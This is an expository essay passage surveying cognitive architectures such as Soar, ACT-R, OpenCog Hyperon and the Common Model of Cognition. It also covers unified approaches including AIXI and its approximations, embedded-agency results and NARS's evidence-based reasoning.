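The classic argument for designing the whole first comes from Allen Newell, co-inventor of the General Problem Solver. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) commented on a set of psychology experiments that he admired but worried would never add up to a theory of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether people process things one at a time or in parallel. He compared this to playing twenty questions with nature, except that the answers never became final. For example, people who hear a different series of items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. Eighteen years and hundreds of papers after the first explanation of this finding, *Science* had just published another.

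Newell argued that people can do the same task by very different methods, depending on their goals and what they know. As long as a theory leaves the method open, someone can always reinterpret the result. He thought such theories lacked a control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. He compared this to a programming language, where we can't work out what a program can do from a list of operations such as addition and logarithms unless we also know how the language orders, repeats and chooses between them.

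Allen Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the experimental task, study one complex task such as chess in full, or write a single program that would read the instructions for many different experiments and carry them all out. A cognitive architecture is an attempt to write such a program.

This is a strong argument against expecting separate findings to combine by themselves, but a weaker one for designing the combination by hand, because a neural network trained on thousands of tasks is also one program for many tasks. Newell would probably have objected that nobody can read the network's control structure.

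### How Soar solves a problem, and then solves it faster

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed their own candidate, Soar, in the early 1980s. *Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1986) says the ultimate goal of such work is to provide the foundation for a system capable of "general intelligent behavior". Soar is still used as open-source software, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains how the current version works.

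Like the expert systems of the same period, Soar stores its skills as if-then rules. Its actions, such as moving forward or recalling a fact, are separate from the rules and are called operators. Some rules propose operators, others evaluate the proposals, and others carry out the chosen one. All the rules that match the situation fire in parallel, but Soar selects only one operator at a time.

One of Laird's examples is a robot choosing a route through a building. Suppose that it is in a hall and has to reach the laboratory. The hall has doors to an office, a kitchen and a library, and only the library has a door to the laboratory. The robot has a map and a rule that prefers any move leading straight into the goal room, but no other rules for choosing between moves. On its first attempt, Soar goes through these steps:

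1. Working memory, which holds the current situation, contains the robot's location, the map and the goal.
2. A rule that allows movement through any open door matches three times, and so proposes three operators: go to the office, go to the kitchen, go to the library.
3. A fixed decision procedure checks for preferences among the three. There are none, so it cannot choose.
4. This failure is an impasse. Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace in which it can select operators without disturbing the original problem. The subgoal here is to break the tie.
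5. In the substate, the robot uses its internal model of each move to work out what would follow. The office and the kitchen lead only back to the hall. From the library, it could go straight into the laboratory.
6. The substate produces a preference for the library. That resolves the impasse, so Soar removes the substate and the robot sets off.

Soar then learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the preference and finds which facts about the original situation they relied on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. The rule would be roughly that if the goal is room G, and a proposed move leads to a room R that has a door to G, then Soar should prefer that move. The rule does not name particular rooms, and it leaves out the colour of the walls because nothing in the reasoning depended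 on it.

The next time the robot is two doors away from its goal, the new rule fires as soon as the moves are proposed. The robot chooses in a single decision cycle, without reaching an impasse or imagining a trip to the kitchen. The rule would work just as well in another building if the robot had a map of it.

Soar handles other gaps in knowledge the same way. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator but has no rule for carrying it out. If that operator is "fetch", the robot can break it down in the substate into finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Soar therefore has no separate planning module. The agent plans when it lacks the knowledge to act immediately, and with practice chunking replaces the planning with rules. These rules depend on the knowledge used in the substate, so if the robot's map is wrong,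 even careful reasoning from it will produce a wrong rule.

Soar also has a semantic memory for facts, an episodic memory for snapshots of past situations, and a spatial-visual system for images. Reinforcement learning adjusts the choice of operators when other preferences do not settle it. To show how the parts cooperate on a question that no single memory could answer, Laird asks the reader to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when they last saw that person's sister. A Soar agent interprets the instructions with rules and semantic memory, rotates the word in the visual system, and recognises "MOM". It then finds the mother's sister in semantic memory and searches episodic memory for the last meeting.

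### ACT-R and the Common Model of Cognition

ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, looks much like Soar, but its main purpose is to explain human thinking. A model that does mental arithmetic faster than people, or never makes their mistakes, has therefore failed. The project's description, which Wang quotes, lists models of tasks from memorising words to controlling aircraft. Researchers compare each model's results with those of people doing the same task.

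This purpose affects the design. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) explains that ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, whereas Soar's has no size limit. An ACT-R model must therefore repeatedly store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them. This is inconvenient for building a robot, but it helps the model reproduce the limits of human short-term memory.

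How long a retrieval takes, and whether it succeeds, depends on a quantity called activation. Leaving out the effects of context and random noise, the usual formula for the activation *A* of a stored fact is

*A* = ln(Σ *t*^(−0.5))

where the sum runs over every past use of the fact and *t* is the number of seconds since that use. The retrieval time is proportional to *e*^(−*A*), or one divided by the sum. A fact used once, four seconds ago, has a sum of 0.5. If the single use was 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 and retrieval takes five times as long. A fact used at both times has a sum of 0.6 and comes back fastest. If the activation is too low, the retrieval fails, and because of the noise the model sometimes retrieves the wrong fact. So the same few equations predict both response times and errors.

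Soar and ACT-R also differ in how quickly they acquire a skill. Soar can use a new rule immediately, but ACT-R has to learn the same rule several times before it displaces the older, slower ones. Soar's faster learning is useful in an agent but makes it a less accurate model of a person, so Laird's group had to modify it to need repetition too when they wanted it to match the way people learn procedures.

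In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and the ACT-R researcher Christian Lebiere set out the Common Model of Cognition, based on what Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's Sigma had in common. Sigma handles symbols and probabilities in a single kind of network. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as having a central working memory, two long-term memories that learn, one for skills and one for facts, and modules for perception and movement. Processing runs in parallel, but people make only one decision per cycle of about 50 milliseconds, and complex behaviour such as planning comes from a series of cycles. The model has sixteen such assumptions. There is no consensus yet on emotion or metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

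LIDA, another architecture, follows global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, and puts more emphasis on attention. Small specialised processes form coalitions that compete for a limited workspace, and LIDA broadcasts the winning content to its memory and action processes. Rosenbloom and colleagues think the workspace corresponds naturally to the Common Model's working memory.

Bello and Bringsjord objected, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, that the standard of evidence for this convergence was inadequate. One reason for caution is that the three architectures are not independent. Rosenbloom helped create both Soar and Sigma, and all three belong to a tradition that Newell did much to start, so the agreement may partly reflect their designers' shared training.

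Brain scans provide another kind of evidence. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) cites an analysis of 200 people performing seven tasks, in which activity across brain regions was consistent with the model's connections. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a paper on Parkinson's disease, reports that the model also fitted such data better than alternative models did. These findings make the arrangement of modules more plausible as a description of human cognition. They do not show that the modules are enough to produce intelligence, and the model does not include that claim. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) calls the model "radically incomplete, and not directly executable".

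### OpenCog, Hyperon and cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has pursued an architecture less concerned with human psychology. In his system, OpenCog, learning and reasoning methods share one large store of knowledge. OpenCog descends from Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run many pattern-recognising programs across the internet, and its successor, Novamente. Developers released much of Novamente as open-source software in 2008, under the name OpenCog. Around 2020 they began planning a rebuild because OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale well. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe the new version in *OpenCog Hyperon*.

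The shared store is the Atomspace, a graph whose nodes and links are both called atoms. A link can join any number of nodes, not just two as in an ordinary graph. It can also point to other links, which lets the system represent a statement about a statement. For example, the system can record that Tom doubts that Sophia is a robot by connecting Tom to the link that represents "Sophia is a robot".

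Hyperon adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are collections of atoms. Its central operation is pattern matching. If the Atomspace contains the expression `(Sophia is a robot)`, the query `($x is a robot)` matches it, with the variable `$x` standing for Sophia. A program can then put the name into a template such as `(I know $x the robot)`. Because programs and facts are in the same store, a program can search and rewrite other programs, or itself. Alexey Potapov, one of the language's designers, explains that with a Python library instead, the system could not reason about much of its own code.

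Several methods work on the Atomspace. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes the version for the older OpenCog, including probabilistic logic networks (PLN), a system for reasoning with uncertain statements. Suppose that PLN knows what fraction of As are Bs (*s*_AB) and what fraction of Bs are Cs (*s*_BC), and also how common Bs and Cs are in general (*s*_B and *s*_C). Its basic deduction rule estimates the fraction of As that are Cs as

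*s*_AC = *s*_AB × *s*_BC + (1 − *s*_AB) × (*s*_C − *s*_B × *s*_BC) ÷ (1 − *s*_B)

The first part covers the As that are Bs, and the second covers the rest. Suppose 80 per cent of the machines in a workshop are robots and 90 per cent of robots need charging. Among machines in general, 10 per cent are robots and 20 per cent need charging. The estimate for the workshop is then 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 74 per cent. This assumes that being in the workshop makes no difference to whether a robot, or any other machine, needs charging. If the workshop is where people bring machines with flat batteries, the estimate will be too low.

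A large Atomspace allows too many possible deductions for the system to try them all, which is the combinatorial explosion again. OpenCog addresses this with economic attention allocation, or ECAN. Every atom has a short-term importance, which affects how much processing it gets now, and a long-term importance, which affects whether it stays in memory. Importance spreads between connected atoms, and the system strengthens the connections between atoms that tend to be important at the same time.

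Goertzel's central claim is that these methods will show cognitive synergy, meaning that when one gets stuck, the system can translate the problem into a form that another can handle. For instance, a process that finds frequent patterns in past experience might help a logical search that has too many branches. If the claim is right, the combination should solve problems that none of the methods can solve alone. Researchers could test this by removing the methods one at a time and seeing what the system can no longer do.

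The 2017 paper offers a formal account of synergy but not such a test. It leaves for later the details of how the account applies to OpenCog, and acknowledges that the control of OpenCog's processes did not yet systematically follow the formal scheme. Soar has a more definite answer to the same problem, since an impasse specifies exactly when the agent is stuck and where the result must go.

The earlier systems led to research papers and limited practical uses in language processing and signal analysis. By October 2023, the Hyperon team had published code, a formal specification of how MeTTa programs run, and small demonstrations. One demonstration was a short implementation of a set theory in which sets can contain themselves, which is evidence that the language can express unusual ideas concisely. Hyperon had no practical applications yet. Goertzel and colleagues believe the design is broad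 enough to reach human-level AGI, but cognitive synergy on that scale remains a hypothesis.

### The criticism that little has come of it

Soar has a longer record than Hyperon, so it is a better test of the usual criticism that decades of work on architectures have produced few systems that can compete on any task. In the 1990s, however, TacAir-Soar used more than 8,000 rules to fly all the US tactical air missions for planes in training simulations. Soar has also controlled more than twenty real robots. An agent called Rosie has learned over 60 games and puzzles, as well as tasks for mobile robots, from a person's instructions in restricted English. Rosie can generalise from a single lesson, which is very efficient learning, although Chollet's definition of intelligence requires us to account for the considerable knowledge Rosie starts with.

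Yet TacAir-Soar was still the largest Soar system when Laird reviewed the field in 2022, and his own assessment of Soar is as damaging as any outside criticism. He rated it on fifteen capabilities that a human-like agent needs. Eight got a "yes", including real-time operation and reasoning about the past and future. Five got a "partial", including language and learning from experience. Two got a "no": a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He added that a "yes" often means only that some agents have shown the capability on some tasks, and that a harsher judge would change many of them to "partial".

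After forty years, Laird felt that Soar still lacked essential elements. Above all, it could not "bootstrap" itself from its architecture and some initial knowledge into an agent capable of a wide range of tasks. Even Rosie made little progress without close human guidance.

Large models have since done much better at something close to this. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals without instructions. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. No Soar agent in Laird's review comes close to that kind of independence. But the difference between the two scores gives some support to the architects' general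 view, since what a system keeps in memory between steps can matter a great deal.

One of the three main replies from defenders of designed architectures is that their work has had little money. In a paper with colleagues, Goertzel jokes that Hyperon would be far better funded if he had thought of turning his early network designs into a digital currency. Goertzel (2007) said in a talk that few people worked on AGI because it was harder in practice than narrow AI. Small budgets make a lack of finished products less surprising, but they don't show that more money would have produced them.

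A related reply is that these systems lacked scale, and this has some force for OpenCog. The hardware of the 1990s could not support its predecessor, Webmind, and OpenCog itself ran much more slowly than modern neural-network software. The reply is less convincing for Soar. Laird reports that Soar's memories have held millions and even tens of millions of items while still responding in real time, yet he found the same gaps. Soar lacked a way to fill those memories with broad knowledge without much human work.

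The reply about different aims is the best of the three, at least for ACT-R, whose users never set out to win benchmarks. Soar can also serve as a psychological model. One version does a word-association test in which, for example, the answer to "swiss", "cake" and "cottage" is "cheese". It accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in how difficult people find the problems, and a system could do well on the test without doing that. But Soar is mainly meant to support general agents, and the criticism still applies to it in that role.

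### Adding a language model

Common sense was one of Soar's two outright failures, but LLMs have a great deal of it, which makes combining them with a cognitive architecture attractive. The LLM would supply broad knowledge and language, while the architecture would supply lasting memory, explicit goals and a record of why the system chose each action.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a design in which Soar controls a robot with help from an LLM. The LLM would translate people's words into symbols that Soar can use, provide general knowledge, and translate Soar's symbols back into words. The team had built other agents that gather knowledge from an LLM, but had so far done little to connect one to this agent.

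*NL2GenSym* (2025) goes further by using LLMs to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. If this works reliably, it removes much of the hand-coding that held back both expert systems and Soar. But errors are more dangerous here than in conversation, because a bad rule stays in memory and can affect every later decision it matches.

Knowledge can also flow from the architecture to the LLM. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tested whether they could predict an ACT-R model's decisions from the internal activity of Llama 2, an LLM. They also trained Llama on those decisions to see whether it could absorb the architecture's knowledge. For Hyperon, *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) proposes a "Neural Space", which would let MeTTa programs query an LLM the same way they query the Atomspace. Logical reasoning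 in the Atomspace could then guide the LLM's retraining.

Other researchers have put the LLM at the centre and borrowed the controls around it from cognitive architectures. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* gave the rationale for this. A Soar-style rule indicates a possible change to memory, and an LLM similarly gives probabilities for possible additions to a text. Both therefore need something to decide which change to make, a problem that architecture designers have worked on for decades. The borrowing can be modest. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses LIDA's competition and broadcast only to monitor whether an agent's software tools are working and to decide which problem gets priority.

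Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, examined how much has carried over in general by comparing the mechanisms of ten older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R, LIDA and Sigma, with those of eight general software frameworks for LLM agents and 42 more specialised systems. They graded each similarity from 0 to 4 to avoid being misled by names. A feature merely labelled "reflection" gets 0. A mechanism gets 3 if a definite trigger makes it change what the agent does, and 4 if experience also changes how the agent uses it in future.

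They found that modern agents already have substantial versions of many old mechanisms, such as memory that adapts, recovery from failure and the learning of reusable skills. The developers often seem to have arrived at them independently. This is better evidence of convergence than the agreement between Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, because the people involved had less in common. The grades are provisional, though, because no second person had coded the systems independently.

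The gaps Fan and Lan found were mostly in the connections between mechanisms. An LLM agent may detect a failure, try out a solution in isolation, or store a new skill. But no system they reviewed responded to a specific kind of impasse by opening a separate substate and then turning the solution found there into a permanent rule, as Soar does when its robot finds its way to the laboratory. They propose adding this sequence to an LLM agent and comparing it with the best existing alternative, without assuming that it will help.

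## The case for a single principle of intelligence

After forty years of work on Soar, Laird still found essential elements missing. One response is to keep adding parts, but some researchers think intelligence follows from a single principle that produces planning, learning and reasoning in different circumstances. Wang calls their strategy unified because they build a core system around one technique and then extend it step by step. He notes the risk that intelligence may have too many aspects for any one theory to explain and reproduce.

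Wang puts three active projects in this category: AIXI, his own NARS, and AERA. AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, while NARS and AERA are designed for machines that never have enough. An obvious complaint about such projects is that the exact ones can't be used in practice and those that can be used are unproven.

### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the Dartmouth workshop, published in 1964. Suppose someone wants to predict the next digit in the sequence 01010101. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program whose output starts with those eight digits. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, and the probability of each next digit is proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it. If a 20-bit program goes on alternating and a 30-bit program switches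 to printing only ones, the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight. If those were the only two programs, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 99.9 per cent.

Solomonoff induction learns quickly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares it with a predictor that already knows how the data arise. If a computer could simulate the source of the data, and the informed predictor makes *E* errors, the number of extra errors that Solomonoff induction makes grows at most in proportion to √*E*. A hundredfold increase in *E* therefore raises the limit on extra errors only about tenfold.

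In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argues that AI went wrong early on by choosing logical deduction as its foundation instead of this kind of induction. He thinks researchers settled for practical but limited algorithms when they could not make the logical foundations work. He admits that this is a caricature, but it explains why he regards the narrow turn as a theoretical mistake, whereas Nilsson stressed funding and respectability.

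### AIXI's equation

Prediction alone does not tell a machine what to do. In 2000, Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff induction with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The resulting agent, AIXI, interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, then receives an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ, and this continues until a final cycle *m*. In its simplest version, AIXI chooses its next action by this equation:

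*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q* : *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

1. *U* is the reference machine, a general-purpose computer, and *q* is a program that simulates a possible environment. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce every observation and reward so far, given the actions that AIXI took. A program that gets even one of them wrong drops out.
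2. Each remaining program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so simple environments count for more.
3. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. AIXI averages this total over the futures that the remaining programs predict, using their weights. The result is the expected reward.
4. The alternating "max" and Σ are a search through possible futures. At each later point AIXI would choose the best action given what it had seen by then. "Arg max" picks out the immediate action that leads to the highest expected total.

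Suppose that AIXI faces two levers. It has pulled lever A several times, receiving a reward of 0.4 each time, and has never pulled lever B. Only two programs fit this record. In the 10-bit program, A always gives 0.4 and B gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, A gives 0.4 and B gives 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI treats the shorter program as 80 per cent likely and the longer one as 20 per cent likely.

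| Pulls left | Expected total from A alone | Expected total from trying B first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | A |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.24 | B |

If AIXI tries B with three pulls left, there is a 20 per cent chance that B pays 1, in which case AIXI pulls it twice more and collects 3 in total. Otherwise it gets nothing from B and returns to A for a total of 0.8. The average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.24, slightly better than staying with A. Either result also eliminates one of the programs. AIXI therefore experiments when enough time is left to use what it learns, without needing a separate rule for curiosity.

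A single principle is attractive because a one-line equation produces learning, planning and exploration, which an architecture like Soar handles with separate mechanisms. Hutter compares this with fractals, whose endless detail comes from repeating a very short formula. The equation does not include logical reasoning, but he expects AIXI to acquire it if it helps to collect reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how AIXI might learn chess from wins and losses alone. The agent would first lose every game, then learn which moves are legal, then delay its defeats, and finally work out the goal and beat all grandmasters. Hutter presents this as a qualitative argument and acknowledges that most of his claims about such emergent abilities still need proof.

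### Why nobody can run AIXI

The last sum in the equation covers infinitely many programs. Some run for a very long time before they print anything, others never print anything, and no general method can tell which are which. A computer could keep a running total, adding each program's weight when that program produced a matching output. But it could never rule out that a short program, which has a large weight, would produce a matching output later.

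Some uncomputable quantities are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter showed that the standard version, with an infinite future, is not, for two reasons. One is that two actions may look equally good to a thousand decimal places and further calculation may never separate them, so the program's choice may never settle. The other is that the usual definition of expected reward assumes that the environment never ends, which no finite calculation can establish. Leike and Hutter changed the definition of value and allowed the agent to choose any action within a small margin of the best. This nearly optimal AIXI is limit-computable, but its answers may take extremely long to settle.

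Another approach is to limit the programs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each of them *t* steps of computing time per cycle. The programs here are complete agents, and each proposes an action and estimates the reward it will get. The method works as follows:

1. Before starting, AIXItl goes through all possible proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own reward.
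2. In each cycle it runs every remaining program that is short enough, and stops any that exceeds the time limit.
3. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

The proofs are necessary because a bad program could otherwise be selected by predicting a huge reward. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that has such a proof, on a measure based on the estimates. But each cycle takes on the order of 2^*l* × *t* time. If the limit is 100 bits, about enough for twelve letters of ordinary text, and each program gets a thousandth of a second, one decision could take about 40 billion billion years. The theorem also doesn't cover programs, however good, that lack a short proof that they never overestimate their reward.

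### A version that plays small games

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, gave up universality to get an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models called prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits of the agent's history. An algorithm borrowed from data compression averages over all such trees up to a fixed depth, giving simpler trees more weight. To plan, the agent samples possible futures and spends more of its search on the promising ones.

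The agent had no knowledge of the rules of any game. It came close to the best possible performance on eight small problems, although the amount of experience it needed varied widely. These are four of them:

| Problem | What the agent must learn | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | Where the reward is, although all cells look alike | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
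| Tiger | When to open a door that may hide a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | The legal moves and how to beat a random player | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | Betting with a three-card deck against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

In Tiger, gold is behind one door and a tiger behind the other. Finding the gold earns a reward of 10, and finding the tiger brings a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after a single report therefore loses 6.5 on average. After two matching reports, the chance of being correct is about 97 per cent, and opening the door gains about 6.7 on average. So the agent has to learn to gather information before acting, despite the penalty for listening. In a harder version, it must also stand up before opening a door but can hear the tiger only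 while sitting. In that version, the full agent averaged 3.97 per cycle, while an agent with the same learned model but a simpler, one-step planner averaged −0.97.

The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could see very little of the maze. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because the trees would have to be so large that learning them would take too much experience. The agent also needed a separate rule for trying random actions, since it could not look far enough ahead to account for the value of exploring.

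This agent partly avoids the choice between being exact and being usable. Veness and colleagues prove that the average reward of an ideal version approaches the maximum as its lifetime grows, provided the environment follows fixed rules, depends only on a limited stretch of recent history, and never allows an irreversible mistake. They concede that the argument is not completely rigorous for the program they ran. The conditions also limit the theorem's generality, because a world without irreversible mistakes is very unlike the real one.

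### When the reference machine is a bad one

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI might not behave well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence score, but that other agents may do better in any particular environment. The score depends on the choice of reference machine, and Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice can also ruin AIXI's behaviour.

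Suppose AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction. Take a policy that gets only every third bit right, and choose a reference machine that gives one environment ten times the weight of all the others together. Like the environment that favoured doing nothing, this one stops all rewards at the first departure from the policy. If AIXI follows the policy, it expects about a third of the available reward. If it departs, it expects nothing from the heavily weighted environment and at most the full reward from the others, which have 1/11 of the total weight, so it expects at most about 9% of the available reward overall. AIXI therefore sticks to the policy and gets fewer bits right than random guessing would.

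Experience does not correct the mistake, because as long as AIXI obeys, the punishing environment predicts exactly what the others predict, and its share of the weight never falls. AIXI could find out that the threat is empty only by disobeying, which it expects to be ruinous. Leike and Hutter call this initial weighting a dogmatic prior.

A bad reference machine causes Solomonoff induction to make only a limited number of extra errors, because it sees the next digit whatever it predicts. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. This difference seems to me the most important fact about AIXI, because it means the strong guarantees for prediction do not carry over to action.

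AIXI meets a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, but this does not show that it is better than other agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this standard, because for any policy, some computable environment rewards exactly the choices it makes and punishes the alternatives.

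Adding exploration helps, because the agent then tests its beliefs about which actions are harmful. But an agent that must eventually try everything will also try actions it has good reason to expect will be disastrous. The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Leike and Hutter had allowed that AIXI might be a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of universal Turing machine.

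### Putting the agent inside its world

AIXI's equation also places the agent outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to simulate the player. A real machine is part of the physical world, which can damage or alter it.

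Other agents cause a related difficulty. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. When two AIXIs meet, their beliefs therefore lack what theorists call a grain of truth, which means giving some weight to the way the world really is.

The leading remedy is a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about whether a program will print 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the program consults the same device. The oracle can answer at random when any fixed answer would be wrong. For example, a program could ask whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, so the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half,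 and neither answer is wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter therefore regard an AIXI with such an oracle as better founded than the original, though they list its need for unlimited computation as a serious limitation.

Wyeth and Hutter also tested a more direct remedy, applying Solomonoff induction to the agent's actions and observations as one sequence. It can fail even in a simple world that repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the predictor keeps falling short of certainty that the next observation will match the action, however long the pattern has held. No computer program could generate such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose one.

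Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that a predictor with a reflective oracle does learn partial patterns of this kind. The proof considers a hypothesis that follows the pattern where it applies and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The oracle allows the predictor to include this hypothesis among those it averages over, so the predictor can do only a limited amount worse than the hypothesis in total. The two differ only where the pattern applies, so all of that shortfall occurs there.

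Placing the agent inside its world can also change what counts as a rational choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. It discusses two identical copies of an AI playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because neither player's choice affects the other's. An agent that predicts itself can treat its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate, and so cooperates. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that is rational. The answer depends on whether an agent should consider what its choice indicates or only what it causes.

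In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) dropped the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and otherwise acts at random. If its beliefs have a grain of truth, its expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best still available, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. The guarantee covers only reward that is still available, so an agent that has fallen into a trap can satisfy it by doing as well as the trap allows.

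### NARS and the weight of evidence

Wang designed NARS, short for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to fit his definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Since new evidence may overturn any belief, NARS records how much evidence it has for each one. If *w* is the total amount of evidence and *w*⁺ is the positive part, the belief has two numbers:

frequency = *w*⁺ ÷ *w*

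confidence = *w* ÷ (*w* + 1)

If 9 of the 10 ravens seen so far were black, the belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. Confidence reflects how little the next observation could change the frequency, not the probability that the belief is true. An eleventh raven would move the frequency to either 9/11 or 10/11, and the gap between these, 1/11, is one minus the confidence.

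If a second, separate sample contains 8 black ravens in 10, NARS adds up the evidence to get 17 in 20. The frequency falls to 0.85, while the confidence rises to 20/21, or 0.95. The system records where its evidence came from to avoid counting the same ravens twice.

Deduction uses the same two numbers. To get the frequency of a conclusion, NARS multiplies the frequencies of the two premises. To get its confidence, it multiplies both frequencies and both confidences. Suppose that NARS is fairly sure that a bird in the garden is a raven, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. Combined with the pooled belief about ravens, this gives:

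frequency = 1 × 0.85 = 0.85

confidence = 1 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.73

The conclusion that the bird is black is less certain than either premise. If NARS adds the belief that black things get hot in the sun, with frequency and confidence both 0.9, the confidence of the next conclusion drops to about 0.50, the same as a single direct observation would provide. Other rules, for generalising from examples or inferring possible explanations, also produce beliefs with a frequency and a confidence, so Wang can present reasoning and learning as one process.

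The constant 1 in the confidence formula is a convention, but it can affect decisions. NARS chooses between competing answers using a combined score, confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5. A belief that held in 3 cases out of 3 scores 0.875, and one that held in 9 out of 10 scores 0.864. If the constant were 2, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.83, and the order would reverse. So NARS depends on an arbitrary choice, as AIXI does. The choice matters less in NARS because its effect fades as evidence accumulates, whereas a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever collecting the evidence it needs.

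### How NARS divides its time

AIXItl gives every candidate program the same amount of time, which is why it is so slow. NARS gives each task a priority and works on many tasks in small steps. In each step it picks a task at random, favouring those with high priority, combines it with a related belief, and stores any conclusions. If three questions had fixed priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they would get about 60, 30 and 10 of the next 100 steps. In practice, priorities decay over time and new input can raise them, so an urgent question can get most of the steps. When memory is full, NARS discards the items with the lowest priority.

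NARS may later replace an early answer with a better one. It can also miss an answer that its beliefs imply because it did not spend enough time on the necessary steps. The formulas for evidence measure how well supported a conclusion is, but they do not determine which of the many possible conclusions are worth drawing.

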